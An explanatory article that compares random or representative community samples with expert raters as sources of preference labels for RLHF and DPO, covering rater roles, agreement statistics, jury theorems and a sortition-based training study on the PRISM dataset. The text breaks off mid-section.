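# Random community samples and expert raters as sources of preference labels

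## What preference labels are for and what each kind of rater can add

A preference label is a recorded human judgment of whether one AI output is better than another, or of how good or safe a single output is. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels to train new models and test finished ones. The people who give the labels are raters, often called "annotators" or "labelers" in the technical literature.

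A model trained on preference labels learns to write what its raters liked, so the choice of raters matters. Developers can pick a community sample, a group that mirrors or covers a population, regardless of what its members know about the subject. One version borrows sortition, or selection by lot, from citizens' assemblies, which governments fill this way, usually within quotas so that the panel resembles the public. Or developers can pick expert raters for their training or professional experience, such as physicians for medical answers. The two pools can give different labels to the same answer. Whether either pool is mistaken depends on the standard that makes a label right, which might be a fact, a community's view, or the decision of people entitled to decide.

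### From a label to a trained model

Before any rater sees it, a language model just continues text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

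Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers, which teaches it the format. Next they have it write two or more answers to each of many prompts and ask raters which answer they prefer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, then use its scores to improve the first model.

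The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula ties those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Training assigns each prediction a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to keep the total penalty across all comparisons small.

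The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, so developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from the starting model. No rater needs to read the answers at this stage because the reward model replaces the raters, but it also reproduces any tastes or errors they shared.

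Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any set of scores, the ideal language model (the one with the highest reward after the charge for drift) has a known form:

probability of an answer = constant × its probability under the starting model × e^(score / β)

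The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the constant makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Rearranging the formula gives an answer's implied score as β times the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. That term would take a lot of computation to calculate, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores. Predicting raters' choices then requires only the language model and its starting version. DPO therefore trains the language model directly, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters,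 Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning. Many well-known models have since used DPO or a variant of it, including Llama 3 Instruct.

Raters do the same work under both methods. The algebra also shows that training can exaggerate a majority preference when raters disagree. Suppose that 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A reward model fitted to their votes gives A a lead of 0.41, the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. The ideal trained model then multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 if β is 0.1. A starting model that wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing A about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would keep the 60–40 split. Real training only approximates the ideal, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

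Sharpening toward the majority view may be welcome on a question of fact. Rafailov and colleagues say that a language model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but should certainly not assert it half of the time. If 60% of the raters hold the misconception, though, training will entrench it. On a question about what is offensive, the same sharpening means that a minority of 40% of the raters has almost no influence on what the model writes.

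Lambert stresses that a preference label marks only the better of the answers shown, and that both may be wrong. Some developers have collected finer judgments, on an eight-point scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, and then reduced them to a win or a loss before training. Raters also tend to favor long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that flatter them or agree with what they already think.

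Developers no longer need people for all of this work. A program can grade mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable answers, and another AI model can compare two answers for less than a cent. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but low in bias, and AI labels less noisy but more biased. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still have to supply the ground truth for testing AI judges.

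### Kinds of sample and kinds of expert

"The public" in a study of raters can mean several quite different groups.

In a true random sample, every member of a defined population has a known chance of selection. A researcher might draw 1,000 names at random from a complete register of adults and persuade those people to take part. The researcher can then calculate the sampling error. If half of the 1,000 find an answer offensive, the share in the whole population is very probably within about three percentage points of half. This calculation assumes that everyone drawn responds, but in practice some people refuse, and they may differ from those who accept.

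A quota-balanced panel matches the population on a few chosen traits, such as age, sex and region. The researcher sets the share for each group and fills it with volunteers, who may not match the population in other ways. For example, seventy-year-olds who sign up to rate chatbots are probably more at ease with computers than other seventy-year-olds. Choosing among volunteers by lottery means the researcher doesn't make the final selection, but the sample still includes only people who volunteered.

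Some studies instead recruit equal numbers from each group, whatever the groups' real sizes. Suppose, as an invented example, that group X makes up 90% of a population and group Y 10%, and that 20% of X and 60% of Y find a certain joke offensive. The true figure for the population is 24%. A pool of 100 people from each group would give a raw average of 40%, which is a bad estimate of public opinion, but a researcher can correct it by giving each X answer nine times the weight of each Y answer. The equal pool also measures Y more precisely than a proportional panel of the same size. Its error on Y's 60% is about ten points either way, compared with about 21 points for the proportional panel, which would contain only 20 members of Y. By the definitions in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), the equal pool is diverse, because it contains a wide range of relevant differences, but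 not representative, because its make-up doesn't roughly match the population's.

A convenience sample is made up of whoever was available, such as volunteers on a crowdwork site, students, or a company's own staff. It may be large and varied, but nobody can say how far its views are from the public's, because nobody knows how its members came to be in it.

"Expert" is just as loose a term. A licence or degree is the easiest credential to check, and years of practice also count. A content-policy specialist knows how to apply a rule book, which is different from knowing whether its rules are good. A crowdworker who has rated ten thousand answers knows the task very well but may know nothing about the subject. Coyne counts first-hand knowledge among the credentials that can qualify a rater on a factual matter. He also draws on standpoint epistemology, the study of how social position affects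 what people can know, to add that often only the people a decision would harm can foresee the harm. On that view, a wheelchair user may be the expert on a question about wheelchair access, even without a diploma. Coyne also allows for people who are unusually good at detecting what their community believes, as an experienced local journalist might be.

Developers want expert raters who are more likely to be right about the question at hand, and credentials are a proxy for that. An oncologist who has this advantage on chemotherapy has none on contract law.

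### Three roles for raters

In a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues that developers cannot decide which of these people should do the rating until they have settled what the raters are there to do. He finds three roles in the literature, which are seldom named and often confused with one another.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. In the evidence role, they supply independent information about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the people it affects.

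The quickest way to tell the roles apart is by how a designer should respond to a label they disagree with. Under extension, the rater has made a mistake and the designer can overrule the label. Under evidence, the designer has a reason to think again. Under authority, the designer has a reason to comply even if still unpersuaded, as a losing party has a reason to accept a vote.

The three roles lead to four sets of instructions for running a labeling project, because evidence about facts has to be handled differently from evidence about opinions.

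| Role of the raters | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge too far | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own answers, and by agreement between raters | One verdict per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the matter | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement between raters | One verdict per item is usually enough |
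| Evidence about a community's view | A representative pool, or people sensitive to what others think | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both the designers' answers and agreement scores | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random and representative group | As a representative of the community, how would you weigh this? | Avoid both the designers' answers and agreement scores | Needs moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

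Coyne thinks that most ways of combining the roles fail. Authority and extension contradict each other, because a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the company destroys the independence that their authority would need. Extension and evidence usually have different targets, unless the designers simply want to track the facts or public opinion, in which case raters who extend the designers' wishes should do the same. Evidence and authority go together best. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who observes that a court jury's verdict binds people both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are drawn at random from the population.

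Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 instruction to raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, their own convictions, or their community's standards. Different raters will choose differently, and the reward model then learns from labels that reflect a mix of these standards.

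His advice is to split the labeling into separate questions and run each with the role that suits it. He recommends four matches.

Preference labels on style serve mainly as extension. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne thinks the company may decide how it talks because it owns the product. He thinks these labels can also provide some evidence, since raters may know better than the designers what customers like.

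Coyne treats political controversy as a question of authority. His example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but the public has a claim to be heard on whether a widely used system should speak or refuse. Coyne wants the public's input to be binding.

He recommends that the developer gather evidence about the community's view on questions of offensiveness, such as whether it is offensive to reproduce the offensive words in a popular song. The answer depends only on what people in the community find offensive.

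Judging factual accuracy requires evidence about the facts. Whether a medication dose is right doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, and language model designers usually have no special knowledge of doses. Coyne's scheme favors expert raters most clearly for questions of fact like this.

Which kind of rater fits depends on how a developer phrases the question, and one chatbot answer can raise several questions. "Is this dose correct?" is a question for pharmacists and physicians. "Should the chatbot give doses to anonymous users?" is partly a question about acceptable risk, and it isn't obvious that a pharmacist's vote on that should count for more than a patient's. Coyne concedes that splitting the questions doesn't settle how much weight each should carry when their answers conflict. He suggests using the same three roles to decide this, which is consistent with his approach but postpones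 the answer.

Coyne considers the objection that raters can hardly have authority over a company that hires them, writes their instructions and decides how to count their votes. He replies that bodies with power often create offices that then act independently of them or even supervise them, as governments do when they set up agencies at arm's length. In principle, a developer could likewise choose the questions and the counting rule and then not interfere. Coyne attributes this authority to the raters as a group, which he calls a "mini-legislature", and not to a lone crowdworker. The group has it only if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the company has consented to be guided by it.

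So raters could hold authority, but it doesn't follow that any do. The conditions are demanding, and Coyne acknowledges that companies seldom give that consent explicitly. A government also creates an independent agency in public, under a law that others can read, whereas a developer can quietly leave a panel's labels out of the next training run. Unless the company has committed in advance to using the results, a representative panel is hard to distinguish from an opinion survey, and its labels are only evidence of a community's view. Coyne also worries that a company might advertise the public's judgment while keeping control, and so appear to shed responsibility it still has for harms.

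### What agreement between raters measures

Developers often check labels by asking whether raters agree. The raw rate of agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, compares the agreement that occurred with the agreement to expect from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

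Suppose two raters each read the same 100 answers and mark 20 of them harmful and the rest acceptable. They agree that 12 are harmful and 72 are acceptable, so they agree on 84 of the 100. If each had marked a random 20% as harmful, both would have said "harmful" on 4% of the answers (0.2 × 0.2) and "acceptable" on 64% (0.8 × 0.8), for 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

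Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the same two raters had agreed on 84 answers but each had marked half of all the answers harmful, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed calling 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Papers still use these terms, although the cut-offs were based only on the two statisticians' opinion. Fleiss' kappa works with more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing labels and with ordered or numerical scales. For numerical scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise.

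A low kappa indicates a problem under some of Coyne's roles but not others. If raters are applying company policy, or reporting whether a dose is correct, each answer has one right label, so when raters disagree, some of them are wrong. Perhaps the instructions are unclear, or the question is too hard for them. If the raters represent a divided public, they should disagree. Suppose exactly 60% of the population finds each joke in a set offensive. Two random members of the public will agree on a joke 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and chance agreement is also 52%, so kappa is zero. Yet a large random sample would measure the community's view almost perfectly. A developer who removed the dissenters to raise kappa would lose the information about how divided the community is.

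Low agreement in a community sample can also come from tired or careless raters, and kappa does not distinguish them from sincere raters who disagree. Giving raters the same items again some days later helps, since sincere raters should repeat their answers more consistently than raters who click at random.

### When many raters beat a few

On questions of fact, the members of a community sample may be right often enough that their majority does better than an expert. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made the classic argument for this in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its modern form. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability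 that approaches certainty.

If three raters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases (0.6 cubed) and exactly two are right in 43.2% (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a small gain over 60%. The gain is much larger with larger groups. But if each rater is right only 45% of the time, as may happen with a popular misconception, adding raters makes the majority less accurate.

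| Number of raters | Majority right: each right 60% of the time, independently | Majority right: each right 45% of the time, independently | Majority right: each right 60% of the time on average, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 64% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 75% |

The last column shows what happens when raters tend to be wrong on the same questions. It assumes that each rater is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, which are fairly easy, and only 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. The average rater is still right 60% of the time. A big crowd is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so adding raters can't raise its overall accuracy above 75%.

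Raters can make the same errors without ever meeting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes are not necessarily independent just because voters do not influence one another. Shared evidence, shared concepts and even a noisy room will push separate people towards the same error. Raters who compare two chatbot answers see the same instructions, the same screen layout and the same fluent paragraph containing the same false claim. If they all favour longer answers, adding more raters like them will not correct that bias. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) hold that voters' independence is "notoriously violated", and they prove a more modest theorem under weaker assumptions, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The crowd's accuracy is then limited by how often the shared evidence points to the right answer, which is the 75% in the table.

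Agreement scores will not reveal shared errors. Two raters give the same label 52% of the time in the independent crowd and 58% of the time in the crowd with shared errors, yet with 101 members the second crowd is right far less often.

Experts can also share mistakes, as when physicians trained from the same textbooks, but each expert is more likely to be right than a lay rater. Three independent experts who are each right 85% of the time give a correct majority about 94% of the time, which is better than 25 lay raters at 60% and slightly worse than 101 of them. At a dollar a label, 101 lay raters may not cost less than three experts. Combining the two groups with equal votes can also lower accuracy. If 22 people who are merely guessing join the three experts, the majority is right only about 67% of the time.

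So diversity helps on a factual question to the extent that it makes raters' errors less alike. People with different sources and training are less likely to be misled by the same paragraph, and their mistakes are more likely to cancel out. Matching the census does not guarantee this, because a representative panel may share a misconception that is common across the country.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The question of what dose of a drug to give has one, and so does the question of whether most people in a given country find a joke offensive, provided they already have a view. Raters who guess at public opinion can therefore be right or wrong. When a panel exercises authority, there may be no correct answer. A vote of 51 to 50 can still settle the matter, but the developer's reason to accept the result is that the procedure was fair, and a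 larger panel does not make the decision more correct.

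## A panel drawn by lot from an existing pool of raters

Developers often have labels from a convenience sample before anyone checks whether the raters resemble the public. Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), a method that Sana, Wu and Wells proposed in February 2026, tries to correct such a sample. It draws a panel from the existing raters using a citizens' assembly lottery, with quotas that match the US population. The developer then trains only on the panel's labels, or on everyone's labels, weighted by each rater's chance of being drawn.

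Sana, Wu and Wells found that both the panel's own labels and the weights brought a model's answers closer to rules that a separate group of Americans had written. The labels had a large effect and the weights a small one. But the large effect is hard to interpret because the models they compared differed in other ways besides how well their raters represented the public.

### The raters in PRISM

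DemPO needs a dataset that records who each rater is, and few datasets do. Sana, Wu and Wells used PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023 Kirk's team recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork site Prolific and paid them £9 an hour to talk with 21 language models. They asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

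Up to four models answered each opening message, in about 50 words or fewer. The rater placed every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn. Kirk's team gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, because they wanted the raters' own opinions. Any two answers with different scores can serve as a preferred and a rejected answer for DPO.

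In PRISM, "the public" means English-speaking crowdworkers. They were born in 75 countries, but the appendices of *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* show that half were under 35, only 7% were 65 or older, about 65% were white, and 59% had a university degree.

Prolific filled the US and UK samples by quota to make them more representative, using simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. When Kirk and colleagues checked the US sample against the census, they still found too many white and middle-aged people, so they cut it to 230 people who matched the census more closely. The shares of some demographic groups were still off by about seven percentage points. The matching did not account for education, income or politics, and removing people could not fill gaps in the samples, such as the lack of Asian women aged 45 to 54.

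A lottery over this pool can't add the people missing from it either. The organizers of a citizens' assembly invite thousands of randomly chosen people and then hold a lottery among those who accept, whereas DemPO uses a lottery without the random invitations.

### How LEXIMIN draws a panel

The lottery comes from *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Typically, only 2–5% of people invited to an assembly accept, and some groups, such as college graduates, accept more often than others. Organizers therefore set quotas. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and other traits.

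Usually a huge number of panels would meet the quotas, and the method of choosing among them determines each volunteer's chance of serving. The older software that Flanigan's team studied, which they call LEGACY, filled seats one at a time, picking at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. It generally found a valid panel but had little control over anyone's chances. In nine of the ten real assemblies they examined, it gave some volunteers almost no chance. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but the lowest chance for any volunteer was at most 0.03%.

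Their replacement, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of being selected as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

There are too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN builds a short list. It starts with a few panels, works out the fairest lottery over them, and searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. It repeats this until no such panel exists, which means the lottery is the fairest possible, and then draws the final panel from it. Running LEXIMIN on a laptop took between one second and 67 minutes. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits citizens' assemblies, had used it to select more than 40 panels.

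Suppose that a pool of ten raters contains eight graduates and two non-graduates, and that half of the population has a degree. A panel of four must then contain two graduates and two non-graduates. Both non-graduates have to serve, so non-graduates make up 50% of the panel but only 20% of the pool. A program that always picked the same two graduates would satisfy the quotas, but the other six would have no chance of serving. The eight graduates' chances must add up to two, so the lowest can't be higher than 0.25, and LEXIMIN gives each of them that chance.

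### Training on one panel or on everyone's chances

Both versions of DemPO start from each rater's average DPO penalty, which is low when the model favors the answers that the rater preferred:

L(i) = total penalty on rater i's pairs / number of pairs from rater i

Because this is an average, a rater who supplied 60 pairs counts no more than one who supplied 20.

The first version, Hard Panel, draws one panel of k people and discards everyone else's labels. Training then minimizes the panel's average:

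Hard objective = (1 / k) × sum of L(i) over the raters on the panel

Soft Panel keeps the whole pool. It weights each rater by p(i), the rater's chance of being drawn:

Soft objective = sum of p(i) × L(i) over all raters / sum of p(i) over all raters

Sana, Wu and Wells prove that the soft objective equals the average of the hard objective over the panels the lottery might draw. Rater i adds L(i)/k to the hard objective if drawn and nothing otherwise. The chance of being drawn is p(i), so the rater adds p(i) × L(i)/k on average. Summing over the pool gives (1/k) × the sum of p(i) × L(i). Every panel has k members, so the chances add up to k. Replacing k with the sum of the chances gives the soft objective.

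Suppose that two of the eight graduates and both non-graduates in the pool of ten prefer answer A to answer B. A simple count gives A 40% of the votes. With soft weights, A gets (2 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%, and becomes the majority choice. A hard panel consists of both non-graduates and two of the graduates. Of the 28 possible pairs of graduates, 15 give A 50% of the panel's votes, 12 give it 75% and one gives it 100%. The average over all 28 is 62.5%, as the proof implies, although no single panel gives that figure.

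Weighting reduces precision. Each non-graduate now holds a quarter of the total weight, so one eccentric person can change the result a lot. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares) gives 6.4 for this pool of ten, while a hard panel has only four people.

The proof shows only that the two objectives agree on average for any one fixed model. A model trained on one panel may not resemble a model trained with soft weights, because each panel shifts the model trained on it in a somewhat different direction.

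### The comparison with the full pool

Sana, Wu and Wells started with 1,394 PRISM raters who had usable labels and had supplied 57,750 pairs. They set quotas on seven attributes to match the US adult population and used LEXIMIN to draw a panel of 145. The panel met every quota, and no group with a quota was more than 4.4 percentage points from its target.

They then used DPO to train Llama base models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They chose base models so that earlier preference training would not affect the comparison. At each size, they trained one model on the hard panel, one with soft weights, one on the full pool and one on PRISM's own US subset of 230 people. The comparison also included the unmodified base model.

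They compared the models against a 75-clause chatbot constitution that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, for a total of 3,000. All five models answered every question. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question by how well they fitted the clause. It repeated each ranking five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

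The last three columns of the table show how many of the other four models each model beat in a ranking, on average. A mid-ranked model would score 2.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
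| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons between the 8B models, Hard Panel beat the full pool 61.8% of the time and the US subset 57.6% of the time. Soft Panel beat the full pool 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. These last two models probably do differ, but a reader comparing their answers would hardly notice.

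Sana, Wu and Wells also report that the advantage of panels grows with model size, but not every gap grows consistently. Between the smallest and largest models, Soft Panel's lead over the full pool rises from 0.04 to 0.08, and Hard Panel's lead over the US subset rises from 0.16 to 0.34. However, Hard Panel's lead over the full pool, which matters most for the argument, rises from 0.49 to 0.56 and then falls to 0.53. Three model sizes are also weak evidence for a trend, and the 8B model comes from an earlier generation of Llama than the other two.

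### Fewer labels, repeated more often

Among the trained models, those trained on fewer pairs did better at every size. Hard Panel had the fewest pairs and came first, the US subset came second, and the two models trained on all 57,750 pairs came third and fourth. If representativeness were the only cause of these differences, the link between fewer pairs and better results would be a coincidence.

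The training schedule may be another cause. Every model was trained for 3,538 steps, which meant two passes over the full pool's pairs, about 12 over the US subset's and about 20 over the hard panel's. A base model has to learn how to answer a question at all, and it may learn this better from 20 passes over a small set than from two over a large one, whoever the raters were. If so, GPT-5.2 would probably rank its answers higher on most clauses.

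Sana, Wu and Wells checked part of this. They found that training on the two smaller datasets had moved the model's parameters further than training on the full pool, so they retrained those two models for fewer steps, until the movement matched that of the full-pool model. The ranking stayed the same, and Hard Panel's lead over the US subset shrank only from 0.34 to 0.32. Training on the US subset had originally moved the parameters furthest, yet that model finished second, which also counts against the repetition theory. Still, the shortened run went through the hard panel's pairs about 12 times, compared with two for the full pool, so the check weakens the theory without ruling it out.

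A better control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on ratings from 145 people drawn at random from PRISM, with no quotas. If it did as well as Hard Panel, the quotas would have contributed nothing. None of the five models in the study provides that comparison.

In a simpler experiment with PRISM, Kirk and colleagues let a random group choose its favorite among the 21 finished models, then measured how highly various parts of the US sample had rated that model. They repeated this with many random groups. Groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample generally chose better for the population than groups of 50, 20 or 10. When the group size was fixed at 100, groups of men made choices that suited everyone else less well than the choices of groups drawn from the whole sample.

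The make-up of a group therefore mattered even when its size stayed the same. The ratings came from people instead of an AI judge. One result complicates the case for representative panels. The sample as a whole rated the models chosen by groups of 100 white people higher than those chosen by representative groups, but non-white people rated them lower. Representation protected a minority here but lowered the average rating, so a developer who measured only the average would have preferred the all-white panel.

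### One draw of the lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells drew one panel. They computed their confidence intervals by resampling the questions and the judge's rankings, so the intervals account for chance in which questions came up but not in which raters were drawn. The choice of raters matters considerably in PRISM. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using random sets of 100 raters, the results varied enough that the top ten were hard to separate.

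The proof that soft weighting optimizes the average of the objectives of all possible hard panels adds to the doubt. Soft weighting beat the full pool by two points over an even split, while the one hard panel beat the full pool by almost twelve. The two models need not have matched, but if demographic balance were the main cause, soft weighting, which applies the same balance, should have captured much more of the gain. Repetition or a lucky draw would explain the difference more easily. Drawing ten panels and training a model on each would show how much of the difference was luck.

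It is also puzzling that this panel did better on rules written by Americans than 230 raters from PRISM's US sample did, since only 56 of the 145 panelists came from that sample. Another 27 came from the UK sample and 62 from elsewhere. The quotas were based on the US population, but the panel was drawn from PRISM's worldwide pool because limiting the lottery to Americans would have made the quotas harder to fill. Perhaps the seven attributes matter more than nationality, or perhaps the panel's result has little to do with who the raters were.

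Evidence from citizens' assemblies fits poorly with Sana, Wu and Wells's suggestion that LEXIMIN helped by giving people with scarce combinations of traits a real chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues found that the older software mostly disadvantaged volunteers with many over-represented traits, because the quotas left few seats for them. People with scarce traits were needed to fill the quotas. In the one assembly where Flanigan's team looked at combinations such as young women, both algorithms represented them about equally well. LEXIMIN's advantage is that it is fairer to the volunteers, which doesn't necessarily make the panel more representative.

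### What the weights changed

Soft Panel uses the same pairs and number of steps as the full pool, so neither repetition nor a lucky draw can explain its two-point lead. But unlike the full-pool baseline, it both weights raters by their chance of selection and averages within each rater so that everyone starts with equal weight. In the baseline, a rater who supplied three times as many pairs has three times as much influence. Part of the lead may come from reducing the influence of the raters who supplied the most pairs, which needs no demographic data. A model trained on the full pool with equal weight for every rater would separate the two effects.

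The answers raters are shown limit what any weighting can do. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue that PRISM's raters were choosing between answers that were too alike. In surveys that the polling company YouGov ran with 15,000 people, matched to the populations of five countries, they found wide differences in the values people wanted a chatbot's answers to reflect. But nearly all of the 21 language models they tested leaned toward secular values and self-expression in English. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included at least one with traditional values.

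Zhang and colleagues then tested what a model could learn from PRISM if every rater had identical values. They had an AI judge relabel the opening turns of the conversations, always preferring the more traditional answer, for example, or always the more secular one. When compared with the original models on the chosen value, Llama models fine-tuned on these labels won only about half the time, close to chance. Next, they asked a single model to write four new answers to each prompt that "represent diverse values", and relabeled those. Win rates rose to between 70% and 90%.

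If a pool made up entirely of traditionalists could barely teach a model traditional values from PRISM's answers, giving traditionalists a little more weight should do even less. The small effect of DemPO's soft weighting is therefore about what one would expect. The large effect of its hard panel is also harder to attribute to the panelists' values, at least their traditional or secular ones. Panelists may have had more opportunity to express other preferences, such as how cautious or direct an answer should be.

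### An American yardstick and an AI judge

Using the constitution as the target favors the panel, because the panel's quotas and the recruitment of the people who wrote the constitution both aimed to match US adults, while the full PRISM pool was never meant to resemble them. The constitution is still a sensible target for a panel meant to reflect American opinion, and the people who wrote it were separate from PRISM's raters. A win for the panel would show that matching a population brings a model closer to that population's stated rules, but not that the model's answers were more accurate or safer.

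In Coyne's terms, the panel provides evidence about a community's view. The study had no pool of expert raters, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a public panel would do better or worse than experts on any kind of question.

GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71 for first place, but this measures only its consistency. If it misread a clause, it would probably misread it the same way every time. Having some Americans rank the same answers would have shown whether they read the clauses as GPT-5.2 did.

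Sana, Wu and Wells tested for a bias toward length. The longer answer won 53.7% of paired comparisons. Length alone could explain Soft Panel's 52.0% only if its answers were longer in about three-quarters of comparisons, and it could not explain Hard Panel's 61.8%. The order in which the judge saw the answers also made little difference.

### From "democratic" to "pluralistic"

A citizens' assembly also gets its legitimacy from how its members join. They accept an invitation to help decide a public question, and they can see that the lottery was fair. For one assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organizers turn LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels. Lottery machines drew the chosen panel's number live, and every volunteer could check how many panels included them.

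PRISM's raters agreed to take part in research on their own preferences, and a program picked 145 of them about two years later. Most of the 145 did not live in the United States, and they never met, deliberated or agreed to represent it. Under Coyne's conditions, they had no authority over any model, no matter how well they filled the quotas.

The study is on the program of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, under a more modest title, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, with "pluralistic" replacing the original "democratic". This version adds tests of other weighting functions, other panel sizes and a second preference dataset. Its abstract calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent" and does not list a random panel of equal size among the new tests. Hard Panel still gives the strongest result on PRISM, but Soft Panel becomes more competitive when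 a hard panel would discard much higher-quality labels. On PRISM, the panel of 145 left out nine-tenths of the pairs.

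## How much raters' demographics explain their labels

Quotas on age, sex or ethnicity bring a panel's labels closer to the public's only if people who differ on those traits tend to give different labels.

Two raters can disagree about an answer because they belong to groups that see such answers differently, because they differ as individuals even if their backgrounds are similar, or because one of them is inconsistent and would have given another label on another day. Quotas correct the balance between groups, but they leave individual differences to chance and don't reduce inconsistency.

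Average labels differ between demographic groups, sometimes clearly, but a rater's demographics predict that rater's labels poorly. Together, these findings explain the uses and limits of quotas.

### Age and the ranking of chatbots

The clearest evidence of group differences comes from HUMAINE, a public ranking of chatbots that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the raters. The company sells researchers access to participants, so it has a commercial interest in finding that demographics matter.

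One study recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each person picked a topic and typed messages that went to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the person chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities.

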